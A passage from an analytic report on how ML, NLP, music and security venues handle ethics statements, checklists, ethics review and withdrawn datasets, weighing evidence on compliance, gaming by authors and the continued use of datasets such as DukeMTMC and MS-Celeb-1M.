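The similar figures for ISMIR and NeurIPS 2021 suggest that lack of space was not the main reason authors left the statement out, though the comparison is rough because the fields and years differ. Of the 37 ISMIR statements, six reported only ethics board approval and two more did not engage with ethical effects, which leaves 29 papers (22%) that did.

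Nearly all the NIME authors complied, but Barnett and colleagues found most of their statements formulaic, often a single paragraph that followed the wording of the guidelines. The guidelines list funding, conflicts of interest, consent and animal welfare, and leave anything else to the author under a general phrase about context. The authors mostly covered the listed topics. Barnett and colleagues still recommend that audio conferences require a page on ethics, provide good examples and set an earlier deadline. The NIME results give some reason to doubt that a requirement would make authors think more about ethics, although asking them a better question might.

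The topics music researchers wrote about are more encouraging. Of the 29 ISMIR statements, 13 discussed copyright infringement and 8 discussed musicians and sound engineers losing work. Only 6% of the sampled NeurIPS statements had mentioned loss of work in 2020. It is easier to imagine who might suffer from a music generator than from a new optimisation method, and many people who build music generators presumably know musicians.

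Barnett and colleagues also examined 25 prominent papers on music generation, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen had an ethics statement, but only two of those mentioned copyright infringement. The researchers suspect that companies are wary of acknowledging it. This is plausible, since a sentence about infringement could be used against a company in a lawsuit, but the sample is small and the researchers chose nine of the papers themselves.

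*Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (Karamolegkou, Hansen and colleagues, 2024) collected 1,580 ethics statements from natural language processing papers published in 2022 and 2023. The most common type was the disclaimer, in which authors wrote that their work raised no ethical concerns, that they had paid their annotators (people who label data) fairly, or that they followed the ACL's code of ethics. More than a third of the papers identified no ethical issue. Not all disclaimers are empty, because one about pay can report a real choice to spend money on fair wages.

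### ICML's ready-made text

ICML requires an impact statement in a separate section outside the page limit, but it also provides standard text. Authors whose work has only the familiar effects of progress in machine learning may use this two-sentence text to state that they aim to advance the field and that their work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". Hullman joked that one would expect authors to be thinking this even without a requirement.

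Nobody seems to have published a count of how many ICML papers use this text, so it would be a guess to say that most authors paste it in. A program could easily count exact copies. Under its 2026 rules, ICML also publishes the submitted version of each accepted paper alongside the final one, so the same program could find papers whose authors replaced the text after review.

A high count would not prove that authors neglected their duties, either. ICML's *Research Ethics* expects authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly connected with their methods, data or applications, but not to treat speculative uses of general-purpose methods comprehensively. A theorist who pastes the two sentences into a paper proving convergence has done what ICML asked, but in a paper on recognising faces in a crowd, they are minimal compliance at best. ICML warns authors that the text will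 be visible if a reviewer later flags the paper for ethics review, which gives people with risky projects some reason to write their own statement.

### The ACL checklist at EMNLP 2025

Authors at the ACL venues answer 23 questions in five groups. Most groups open with a general question, such as whether the authors used human annotators, and the detailed questions that follow apply only if the answer is yes. Everyone must answer "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" ACL Rolling Review, which runs the venues' shared review pool, accepts a "no" if the authors explain it. It desk-rejects submissions that systematically lack explanations or references to the relevant sections.

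In 2025, EMNLP, a large conference on language processing, published the completed checklists with its accepted papers for the first time. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced the change in June and suggested that authors would want to be extra careful. The announcement was for people about to commit reviewed papers to the conference, so some had probably completed the checklist before they knew that people outside the review process would read it.

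Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, analysed the published forms of 3,214 papers, with 1,809 from the main track and 1,405 from Findings, a second tier for accepted papers with narrower contributions or less exhaustive evaluation. They give the total as 3,124 in one place, which must be a typo, since their 73,922 answers divided by 23 questions come to 3,214. They used a language model to extract the answers, and a manual check of 71 papers found three errors.

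Jinnath and Zhao judged authors' explanations by length. Of 2,074 explanations for a "no" in the main track, 213 were empty and another 721 had ten words or fewer. They counted both groups as inadequate, about 45% of the total. The empty ones clearly break the rule, but many of the short ones may be good. The paper's own example of an explanation, "The artifacts are used with their original license", has eight words and would fail this test. Jinnath and Zhao acknowledge that counting words is crude. Their data establish that about one explanation in ten was missing, but nobody yet knows how many of the short ones were poor.

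The contradictions are easier to interpret. For example, an author might state that the project neither used nor created any datasets, code or models, and then answer yes to a question about documenting them. About one form in six contained at least one such contradiction (281 forms, or 15.5%, in the main track, and 18.1% in Findings). The abstract puts the share at 6% of all checklists, but the paper doesn't show how that figure was calculated and it doesn't match the detailed counts, so this report uses the higher figures.

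These contradictions are good evidence of haste but not of dishonesty, because authors gain nothing from contradicting themselves. Most concerned datasets, code and models, and some authors may have read "use or create" to mean only "create". Jinnath and Zhao suggest disabling the detailed questions whenever the general answer is no, which would remove the contradictions but wouldn't make authors more careful.

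### Papers that do not discuss risks

Jinnath and Zhao found that 53% of main-track authors did not report discussing the risks of their work. They describe these authors as dismissing the risks, and argue that this goes against researchers' duty to the public.

Fifty-three per cent of the 1,809 papers is about 960. Authors answered "no" for only 223 of these, and for most of the other 740 or so they probably ticked "not applicable". ACL Rolling Review's guidance leaves room for that answer. ACL Rolling Review expects many papers to be foundational research without a particular application, and encourages authors to discuss risks if they can see a path to one. A researcher comparing ways of splitting Finnish words into parts may honestly see no such path, but someone who builds a program that guesses people's ages from their messages should see several and would be wrong to tick "not applicable".

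The two cases can't be told apart from the form, because authors who choose "not applicable" don't have to explain why. To find out how often that answer was wrong, somebody would have to read a sample of the 740 papers and judge whether an informed author could have foreseen a specific harm. Two readers would sometimes disagree, but the result would be much more informative than the 53%.

Jinnath and Zhao also treat a "no" as a claim that the work carries no risk, and report that one in six authors who made this claim left the explanation blank. But the question asked whether authors had *discussed* risks, so someone who saw a risk and didn't write about it may also have answered "no". The blank explanations came from 38 of 223 papers, or about 2% of the main track. Those 38 teams broke the rule on a question where an explanation matters more than usual. When authors answered "no" about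 their own use of AI assistants, they left only 3.1% of the explanations blank.

Jinnath and Zhao report far fewer yes answers to questions about the treatment of human annotators than to questions about experiments, and describe this as lower compliance. But authors who used no annotators are supposed to answer no or not applicable to all the annotator questions, so the low figure may mostly show that few projects involved annotators.

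Some "yes" answers were also wrong, because authors who said they had discussed risks cited a limitations section that covered only technical weaknesses. The 53% figure may therefore overstate neglect among authors who answered no or not applicable and understate it among those who answered yes.

### Whether answering "yes" pays

Authors have more reason to exaggerate in their answers if they think reviewers prefer a "yes". Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, studied this using anonymous forms from 10,405 submissions to four natural language processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. Authors had to complete the form, an earlier one that covered only reproducibility, but did not have to include any of the information it listed in their papers.

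Submissions with more yes answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted. When Magnusson and colleagues grouped submissions by their number of yes answers, that number accounted for about half of the variation in acceptance rates between the groups. An author who sees this result might conclude that ticking "yes" when in doubt improves the chance of acceptance. It is also much quicker than running the extra experiments, which could take weeks, and a busy reviewer may not check.

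The correlation doesn't show that ticking boxes helps a submission. Careful researchers report more details and also tend to write better papers, so the two would go together even if reviewers never read the checklist. Submissions with yes marked for every item did worse than the trend predicted. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these researchers gave the same answer throughout because they couldn't leave the form blank. If so, the tactic didn't work, and reviewers were judging the papers themselves.

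The dip may also be partly due to honest papers about datasets, which reviewers seem to value less. An author who answers yes to every question also says yes to having described newly collected data, and submissions with new data had an acceptance rate 5.1 percentage points lower than the rest. Magnusson and colleagues could not compare the answers with the papers because the data they received contained no titles or authors. Their results are consistent with gaming but do not show that anyone did it.

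Incomplete reporting did not rule out acceptance. In nearly one in eleven submissions with a new dataset, authors indicated on the checklist that they had neither shared the data nor described how they collected it. Conferences accepted 28.9% of these submissions, compared with 39.4% of all submissions.

*Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant* (2024) reports on a trial at that year's NeurIPS of an LLM assistant meant to help authors check their answers. Such a tool could catch contradictions like those at EMNLP, and an honest author could use it to find a missing detail before a reviewer did. It would be less useful against gaming, because a program that reads only the paper and the form can't check what happened in the laboratory. An author could respond to a flagged problem by inventing a better explanation instead of doing the missing work.

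### Why authors share code more readily

NeurIPS had more success with code. In 2019 it began to expect, but not require, code with the final version of accepted papers. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, list the objections they heard most often. Some researchers had confidential data, such as medical records. Others used proprietary software, or ran experiments so large that few people could repeat them even with the code.

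Many authors still released code. About 40% reported providing it when they first submitted, and at least one reviewer confirmed it for 71.5% of those submissions. Some of the other claims may also have been true, since a reviewer can overlook a link, but the gap is a reason to be cautious about self-reported answers. Magnusson and colleagues cite a code-sharing rate of 74.4% for the final versions of accepted papers that year. Part of the rise probably comes from comparing accepted papers with all submissions. Pineau and colleagues also found that authors from industry often left code out at first and added it for the final version, perhaps after getting permission from their employers. They stress that code sharing grew with "no coercive measures".

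At the natural language processing conferences that Magnusson and colleagues studied, 45.9% of submissions reported a link to code. Reviewers rated these papers 0.30 points higher for reproducibility on a five-point scale than papers without a link, but accepted the two groups at nearly the same rate, so authors were apparently not sharing code just to get their papers accepted. Reporting of several technical details also seems to have increased after the checklist was introduced, although the evidence compares researchers' manual checks of earlier papers with later authors' answers about their own papers, which are likely to be more flattering.

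Researchers have several reasons to share code that don't apply to impact statements. Shared code brings users and citations, and reviewers take an interest in it. In the NeurIPS 2019 survey, 2,255 reviewers reported looking at the code they had received, and 3,881 of those who had received none wished they had some. But when Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed authors about the 2020 impact statements, most thought that reviewers had ignored the statements. Writing about hyperparameters (the settings of a training run) also takes no new expertise, because authors chose those settings themselves.

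The pattern continued at EMNLP 2025, where authors answered yes more often to questions about limitations, datasets and experiments than to questions about risks, though the difference partly reflects how many papers had a foreseeable application. ICML stated in its 2026 instructions that it would consider reproducibility and code availability when deciding which papers to accept, but it still let authors copy a standard impact statement.

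These rules succeed partly because they ask researchers to release more, which most already wanted to do. They can also discourage researchers from withholding work that others might misuse. A team that withholds its code for this reason has to answer no to the question about code, and at ICML the missing code may count against its paper.

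## Ethics review of conference papers

Ethics reviewers read a paper and can ask for changes, whereas a checklist relies on what authors say about their own work. NeurIPS piloted ethics review in 2020 and expanded it in 2021, and ICLR and the ACL venues run their own versions. Few of these reviews have led a conference to reject a paper. Authors have made changes when acceptance depended on them, but they seldom seem to redo their research in response to an ethics flag if the conference rejects the paper.

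### From flag to decision

The process starts when a technical reviewer ticks a box on the review form to flag a possible ethical problem. The reviewer can also name the type of problem, such as privacy or legal compliance. Area chairs can flag papers too. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that an algorithm then matched each paper flagged that year with two ethics reviewers who knew the subject. NeurIPS had recruited 105 ethics reviewers, many from outside machine learning, and each had four or five papers to read.

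Authors could see immediately whether a reviewer had flagged their paper, but they didn't receive the ethics reviews until the discussion period, when they could reply. Area chairs and technical reviewers could join the discussion. In the most serious cases, the program chairs and the ethics review chairs decided together whether to accept the paper, reject it, or accept it on condition that the authors made changes.

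Reviewers flagged 265 of the 9,122 submissions, or 2.9%. The chairs accepted eight papers conditionally, and their authors did enough to get all eight published. The chairs rejected one paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final version was due.

Most ethics reviewers asked for less, and many only wanted the authors to discuss a problem in the paper. This is unsurprising, since Liu and colleagues found that only a third of that year's accepted papers discussed social effects. Other reviewers asked for more experiments, a different dataset, better documentation or limits on who could obtain the code and data.

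Authors replied to 140 of the 452 ethics reviews, or 31%. This low rate is weak evidence of indifference, because many of the reviews raised nothing to answer. Figures that Bengio and colleagues report for papers with two ethics reviews imply that nearly half of those reviews found no ethical issue. If that share holds for all 452 reviews, and authors replied only to reviews that found an issue, they answered about 60% of them. Other authors may not have replied because their technical scores were already too low for a reply to help.

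Ethics reviewers still only advise. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the review as "not a disciplinary or punitive process" and leaves decisions to the main program committee. The committee may in rare cases reject a paper that grossly violates the conference's code of ethics. In such cases, NeurIPS has given authors detailed guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. It doesn't publicly label flagged papers, and if a paper is accepted, its authors choose whether to publish its ethics reviews.

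Ethics reviewers also start late and have little time. Chen and Lakkaraju (2024), who chaired ethics review at NeurIPS that year, gave reviewers from 16 to 26 July for the main track, a period that began eight weeks after the submission deadline.

### Disagreement about which papers to flag

To study how consistent its decisions were, NeurIPS 2021 sent 882 submissions to two committees that worked independently. The experiment was also a good test of whether reviewers flag the right papers for ethics review. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

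If the committees had flagged papers at random, we would expect both to flag the same paper in about 0.6 cases (23 × 22 ÷ 882). They agreed on three, about five times as many, and an overlap that large would occur by chance only about one time in fifty. So the flags seem to carry some information about the papers. But one committee did not flag 20 of the 23 papers that the other flagged, so most flagged papers would not have been flagged if they had been assigned to different reviewers.

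Agreement within committees was no better. Bengio and colleagues report that 97% of flagged papers were flagged by only one reviewer, although several people had read each paper. Reviewers were unsure what the ethics box was for. Some used it to flag results they found poorly presented, and others to report plagiarism, which was on the form by mistake and should have gone to the program chairs.

The ethics reviewers often disagreed too. When two of them reviewed the same paper, only one found an issue in about 26% of cases, both did in 39%, and neither did in 35%. They also disagreed about whether authors had dealt with a problem adequately. Some of this is to be expected when a lawyer and a computer scientist read the same paper, but it makes it hard for authors to know what the organizers want.

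Reviewers also failed to flag some papers on surveillance and on generating faces or voices, as well as some that used datasets their creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons. The chairs found these papers late in the process by searching the submissions for keywords.

In 2020, Jessica Hullman worried that authors who disclosed a possible misuse might prompt an ethics flag and be penalized for it. The following year, NeurIPS accepted 16% of flagged papers, compared with 25.6% of all submissions, and authors withdrew flagged papers more often (29% compared with 20%). However, reviewers sometimes flagged papers they disliked, so these figures don't show that the flags caused the worse outcomes.

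### Flags since 2021

NeurIPS published counts for two more years. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) gives different figures for 2022 from the retrospective that NeurIPS published a year later (NeurIPS, 2023), and neither explains the difference.

| Year and track | Submissions | Flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, main | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% |
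| 2022, main (2022 account) | 10,411 | 419 | 4.0% |
| 2022, main (2023 account) | 10,411 | 362 | 3.5% |
| 2023, main | 12,345 | 395 | 3.2% |
| 2022, datasets (2022 account) | 447 | 81 | 18.1% |
| 2022, datasets (2023 account) | 447 | 112 | 25.1% |
| 2023, datasets | 976 | 107 | 11.0% |

The larger figure for the datasets track, 112, may come from counting 31 papers twice. Luccioni and colleagues reported 81 flagged papers in that track, including 31 with confirmed ethical issues. Double counting would not explain the gap in the main track.

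In the main track, a change to the review form is a simpler explanation for the falling rate of flagged papers than the one the 2023 chairs gave, that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. In 2022 reviewers could flag a paper without giving a reason. The ethics chairs had to read 115 such papers to find out what was wrong, and they found no apparent issue in 103. Without those 103, the 2022 rate would have been 3.0%, slightly lower than in 2023, when reviewers had to choose at least one area of concern. The fall in the datasets track is more encouraging because it is large whether or not flagged papers with no apparent issue are counted. However, that track had also more than doubled in size and may have attracted different kinds of work.

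Dataset papers have raised more ethical concerns than other papers. Of the 31 dataset papers with confirmed issues in 2022, the ethics chairs rated 25 as serious and another four as severe enough to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance. Issues across the datasets track included consent, privacy and data scraped from the web. The track's own chairs had the final decision, even in the severe cases.

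NeurIPS has apparently not published a count of flags since. Neither the main-track chairs' retrospective on 2025 nor NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) gives one. The pool of ethics reviewers has grown faster than the number of submissions. NeurIPS's fact sheet (2025) lists 641 ethics reviewers for 21,575 submissions, or one for every 34 papers, compared with one for every 87 in 2021.

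ICLR has been more selective about which flagged papers get a full ethics review. In 2023, its program chairs went through 190 flagged papers and sent the ethics committee only those that needed ethical expertise. The committee discussed at least 20 in detail. It gave priority to papers with an average score above 4.5 out of 10, so probably many flagged papers heading for rejection never reached an ethics reviewer. ICLR accepted five papers on condition that their authors addressed the committee's concerns. It accepted others after their authors clarified matters, and rejected the rest for technical reasons.

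The ACL venues also sort flags before assigning ethics reviewers. According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), reviewers flagged 391 papers and the ethics chairs sent 75 for full review. The chairs list outcomes for 56 of these: one had no issue, 24 had minor issues, 27 had major ones, and the committee recommended rejecting four. Three papers with major issues still appeared at ACL or in Findings after their authors responded and senior area chairs supported the papers.

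After receiving reviews from the shared pool, authors committed 19 of the 24 papers with minor issues to ACL 2024, but only seven papers with major issues. Some authors who didn't commit their papers may have been fixing them, and others may have gone to another conference or given up because of poor technical reviews.

The flags remained poor. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) complained in *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* that most flags came with no justification, or with one like "None" or "No ethical concerns". Reviewers also flagged papers for lacking an optional ethics section or just for using human annotators. Some assumed that every paper about ethics needed an ethics review.

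### What authors changed after a rejection

*Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026) followed flagged papers after ICLR had rejected them or their authors had withdrawn them, when the original reviewers no longer had any power over the authors. ICLR suits such a study because even its rejected papers and their reviews are public.

Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with an ethics flag. The number flagged each year rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026, while the conference was also growing. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched a database of publications for later versions, allowing for new titles and different co-authors, and read the likely matches. They could follow the later history of 446 papers.

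For each one they compared the reviewer's concern with the matching parts of the old and new versions.

| What changed after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible that related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording | 153 | 34% |
| Both methods and procedures | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or data access | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or evaluations | 5 | 1% |

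Methods or procedures changed in 76 papers (17%). Some authors removed details that identified people, some obtained people's consent or the approval of an institutional review board (a committee that checks research on human subjects), and others added safety tests or changed how they released their data. These changes are consistent with substantive compliance, although we can't tell from two versions of a paper whether the flag was the reason for them.

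To study motives, Nishi and colleagues read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length and conceded part of it while reviewers could still raise their scores. Some of these concessions were missing from the version they submitted elsewhere. Authors may have made them to win over reviewers and then dropped them, which is close to gaming, but it's also possible that a student ran out of time or a new co-author disagreed with the change. Nishi and colleagues don't report how many of the 25 papers followed this pattern.

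They also invited the 25 corresponding authors to an interview, and three agreed. One, who thought peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers", had mainly added tables and metrics. Another thought several of the reviewers' concerns were fair but saw the central one as a matter of presentation. That team cut the disputed part, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 people for another round of annotation. The third rewrote the abstract and introduction, left the methods and results almost untouched, and compared reviewing to a coin flip. The consistency experiment at NeurIPS gives that comparison some support, at least for flags. But three interviews can only illustrate attitudes, and people who agree to talk about a rejected paper may not be typical.

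The 17% probably underestimates how often researchers act on a justified concern, because many of the flags must have been mistaken and authors whose work was sound had no reason to change it. In six of the 25 histories, the authors already followed the relevant practice before the reviewer raised the concern. At NeurIPS in 2021, both ethics reviewers found no issue in 35% of papers. If the same share of flags was mistaken here, about 290 of the 446 papers had a real problem, and the 76 changed papers would be 26% of those.

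Rewording can also be the right response. At NeurIPS, ethics reviewers often asked only for a better discussion of risks, and an author who adds one has done what they asked. Nishi and colleagues reasonably separate changes in wording from changes in research, because they wanted to know whether flags redirect projects, but not all of the 153 reworded papers should count as evasion.

Abandoned projects are also missing from the data. The researchers could not trace about 1,400 of the rejected and withdrawn papers, roughly three quarters of them, and they acknowledge that some authors may have dropped a project because of the flag. Most of the missing papers were probably abandoned for ordinary reasons or revised too heavily to be recognised. Still, if ethical concerns ended even a hundred of these projects, they would outnumber the 76 that changed.

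Other features of the study could make flags look more effective than they are. The study doesn't compare flagged papers with unflagged ones, whose authors also add safety tests and clean up their data between submissions. The four researchers who sorted the papers met to calibrate their judgements but don't report how often they agreed.

How the papers were selected matters most for interpreting the result, because these authors had already lost their chance at ICLR, and many may have heard about the problem only from one technical reviewer who ticked a box. The eight authors or teams with conditional acceptances at NeurIPS 2021 had heard from ethics experts and would lose a publication if they did nothing. Eight papers are too few to estimate a success rate, but the two cases suggest that authors' willingness to change a paper depends heavily on what they stand to gain.

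Nishi and colleagues want authors who resubmit a paper to confidentially disclose ethics flags from earlier submissions, so that an independent ethics reviewer at the new venue can check whether the problem remains. This would make it harder for authors to drop a concession unnoticed. Mistaken flags would also carry over to new venues, so the independent check would have to be good enough to clear them quickly. Unless most venues joined, authors could avoid the requirement by submitting to one that hadn't. The researchers' other main suggestion is to review ethics before authors submit a full paper, while they can still change the experiments.

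### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University had already tried something similar with grants. Its Ethics and Society Review required researchers to complete an ethics review before they could receive money from a large AI funding programme (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*). The panel looked at risks to people outside the study, such as workers who might lose their jobs or people whom a government might watch, whereas an institutional review board looks at risks to the study's participants.

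Applicants wrote a statement of a page or more with their proposal. They had to describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how the project's design would address them. The organisers added the second requirement after some applicants named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely. Once the funding programme had chosen the proposals it liked, at least two professors read each one, usually one from a related field and one with a different perspective. The panel included philosophers, historians, sociologists and doctors as well as computer scientists.

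If the panel was worried, it asked the researchers to respond, and the two sides talked until they had a plan. The panel could recommend against funding as a last resort, but the programme made the final decision.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It asked for a response from all six large projects and from 10 of the 35 small ones, and eventually supported every proposal. One large project was to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers, and whether a system designed to keep students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers committed to designing the tutor for classrooms with a teacher present, testing it with diverse groups of students and working with experts in educational equity.

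Another team wanted to develop noninvasive stress sensing for workplaces. The researchers acknowledged in their statement that oppressive employers and repressive governments might use it to watch people, but they offered no specific safeguards. When the panel asked which design features would address those risks, they first replied with a data protection plan, which did not address what might happen once a company sold the technology. They eventually promised to explain the importance of the system's privacy features in every paper from the project, and the panel accepted this. It is a real commitment, but it would not stop an employer from building a version without those features.

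In a survey, 58% of the researchers who answered said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. In interviews, only four of 16 researchers could name something concrete they had changed, and two of those changes were significant. One engineering team considered making privacy the central question of its research. Six others expected the review to shape their projects but had not got far enough to say how. Five saw no effect on the design, and one had already collected the data that the panel was concerned about.

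We shouldn't directly compare the four in 16 who named a change with the 17% at ICLR. The Stanford figure comes from what researchers said about projects that had barely begun, and most of the projects in the interviews had passed without the panel asking for anything. Bernstein and colleagues also point out that they didn't measure attitudes beforehand, and that a few people had applied to the programme because it included the review. Researchers from only 23 of the 35 small projects answered the survey, and nobody appears to have checked later whether researchers kept their commitments.

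Even so, the design deals with two weaknesses of conference review. Researchers could still change their plans, and they had a strong reason to cooperate because they wanted the money. For 26 of the 35 small projects, the panel also raised new risks that the researchers might not have thought of themselves. One engineer described spending two hours with colleagues "coming up with bad ways of using this technology" because they didn't want to embarrass themselves in front of the panel. Researchers writing the 2020 impact statements had less reason to make that effort, because their work was already finished and they had little sign that reviewers cared.

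The panel's main limit is that a university can withhold only its own grants, which gives it no leverage over a company that pays for its own research or a student who needs only a laptop and a public dataset. Each round of proposals also takes several hours of professors' time, which would be hard to arrange for the thousands of projects that end up at NeurIPS.

### Ethics rules at security conferences

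Computer security researchers have argued about ethics for longer than machine learning researchers, because their work can harm people directly, for example when they break into a live network or publish a flaw before anyone has fixed it. *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Dralle and colleagues, 2026) examines how the four leading security conferences have handled ethics, using calls for papers going back to 1998 and interviews with 10 senior and 10 junior researchers.

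The conferences began to mention ethics in their calls for papers between 2013 and 2017, but set up most of their formal ethics review after a scandal. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had deliberately submitted flawed code to Linux, the open-source operating system, without telling its developers. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted their paper in 2021. The following year, that conference and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees, whose members question authors of flagged papers and advise the program chairs. Interviewees generally valued these committees and wanted conferences to keep the right to reject unethical work.

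USENIX Security went further in 2025 by requiring every paper to include a section on ethics, for which it gave authors an extra page. Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected over 20% of submissions in the first of that year's two rounds, mainly because the section was missing. According to the program chairs' totals, quoted in a 2025 talk at the CSET workshop on security experiments, they rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions for breaking submission rules of any kind, 245 in the first round and 105 in the second. Authors evidently learned to include the ethics section after the conference rejected papers without it.

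It is less clear whether researchers thought about ethics. More than half of the interviewees said that writing ethics sections helped them reflect, and one reported thinking more about ethics for that conference than for any other. Two junior researchers admitted copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. A former program chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates" the rule, mainly because of the rejections. Twenty interviews can't establish which of these reactions to the rule was most common.

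Authors can get around a rejection by submitting to another conference. One participant in the study by Hantke and colleagues had seen a paper rejected on ethical grounds at one of the four conferences and accepted at another. A single ethics committee for all four would prevent this, and most participants liked the idea but doubted that conferences with separate managements and budgets could run it. Bringing in outside ethics experts had even more support. USENIX Security had already done this in 2025 by pairing philosophers with technical members of its committee, and two interviewees described the arrangement as effective.

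Some junior researchers wanted to consult an ethics committee before starting a project. Senior colleagues recalled that a service for authors with ethical questions had closed because few people used it, and they suspected that the researchers who most needed advice didn't realise they had a problem. Stanford avoided this difficulty by requiring everyone who wanted a grant to take part.

For 2026, USENIX asked authors to attest that they had read the ethics guidelines, considered the ethics of their research and included an appendix on the subject. Hantke and colleagues recommend keeping such sections mandatory, with clear exceptions for work that raises no ethical questions. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) instead makes the ethics appendix optional for the 2027 conference. The organisers still strongly encourage it and can reject papers on ethical grounds.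 They expect most projects to need only a short analysis and want authors and reviewers to focus their effort on research with new or substantial risks.

The 2027 organisers kept the open science appendix mandatory. Authors must say how reviewers can get their code and data or explain why they can't provide them. They may withhold material from the public if releasing it could help attackers or harm the people studied.

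## Datasets withdrawn on ethical grounds

A conference can refuse to publish a paper, but the creators of a dataset can only take down their own copy and ask others to delete theirs. Researchers have kept publishing with several datasets that their creators withdrew after ethical criticism, in two cases hundreds of times within a single year. The creators of those two datasets never asked anyone to stop using them, so it is hard to tell how many of these researchers knowingly ignored a norm.

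### Three withdrawals

DukeMTMC, a collection of video recorded on the Duke University campus, was released in 2016 to test programs that track several people from one camera to the next. That year Microsoft also released MS-Celeb-1M, about 10 million photographs of about 100,000 people, for face recognition research. Microsoft called the people celebrities, but many were fairly ordinary citizens, and nobody had asked for their consent. In 2019 an investigation by Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace, followed by reports in the *Financial Times*, drew attention to the lack of consent and to the use of both datasets in research by companies tied to mass surveillance. Both datasets went offline that April.

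DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M were withdrawn with little explanation. DukeMTMC's lead author apologised in Duke's student newspaper for breaking the university's rules on human subjects by filming outdoors instead of indoors and sharing the video without protections. The dataset's website showed only an error. Microsoft told the *Financial Times* that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M "because the research challenge is over".

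Tiny Images was a collection of 80 million small pictures kept at MIT. In 2020 Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane showed that it contained racist and misogynist slurs, and labels such as "rape suspect" attached to photographs of people who had never agreed to be in it. They argued for removing the offensive categories, and Birhane repeats this recommendation in the thesis *Automating Ambiguity* (2022). The dataset's creators instead withdrew all of it, because they thought the pictures were too small for anyone to find and remove every offensive one. They asked researchers to stop using the dataset and delete their copies.

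Creators who withdrew or cut back a dataset rarely asked people not to use the old data. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2021) compared six such datasets in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, and only the creators of Tiny Images had made that request.

### How often researchers used withdrawn data

The main count comes from *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021), a Princeton study of two withdrawn datasets, DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, and an older face dataset that was still available, Labeled Faces in the Wild. The researchers searched for papers that cited these datasets or their best-known derivatives, including cropped or relabelled versions and models trained on the data. They found 1,393 papers for DukeMTMC, 1,404 for MS-Celeb-1M and 7,732 for Labeled Faces in the Wild. Because many papers cite a dataset without using it, one of the researchers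 read a sample spread across years of publication and recorded what each paper had used. The sample was 20% of the papers for each withdrawn dataset and 400 for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a total of 946 different papers.

Peng and colleagues read a fifth of the papers and found 73 uses of DukeMTMC data and 54 of MS-Celeb-1M data in those from 2020, the year after the withdrawals. This implies about 365 and 270 uses in the full set for that year.

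| What the 2020 papers used | DukeMTMC | MS-Celeb-1M |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | 1 | 11 |
| Derived dataset | 72 | 17 |
| Model already trained on the data | 0 | 26 |

Most researchers had not used the datasets that Duke and Microsoft took down. Of the 72 uses of derived DukeMTMC data, 63 were of DukeMTMC-ReID, a set of images cropped from the original video to test whether a program recognises the same person on different cameras. It stayed online after Duke removed the video. MS-Celeb-1M remained available in full because somebody uploaded it to the file-sharing site Academic Torrents less than two months after Microsoft removed it. Peng and colleagues also found 20 repositories on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that still offered models trained on it.

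An earlier blog post by the same researchers, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC data after the withdrawal, some at leading conferences. Reviewers had evidently let these papers through. Both counts are lower bounds, since the researchers could not find every derivative. But we can't infer from them how much use the withdrawals prevented, because we don't know how many papers would have used the data if it had stayed online.

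### Ignorance, comparison and indifference

Some researchers who used the withdrawn datasets may not have decided anything about the withdrawal. Peng and colleagues point out that a paper published in 2020 could describe work that began before April 2019, or that was already under review by then. Researchers who started later may never have heard that the data had been withdrawn. A doctoral student who downloaded DukeMTMC-ReID from GitHub had no reason to visit the website of the original video, and would have found no explanation there. Even someone who knew that MS-Celeb-1M had been withdrawn could have accepted Microsoft's explanation that a competition had ended.

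Other authors probably used the data to compare their results with earlier ones. Papers on recognising people across cameras usually report scores on several shared benchmarks, and an author who leaves one out can't show an improvement on it. Reviewers may also suspect that the method did badly on it. This explanation fits DukeMTMC, where a large share of the uses were of DukeMTMC-ReID. It fits MS-Celeb-1M less well, because about half of its uses were of ready-made models, which people may have chosen mainly to avoid training their own. However, fair comparison can be a reason there too, since a new face recognition method's results depend on the photographs it was trained on.

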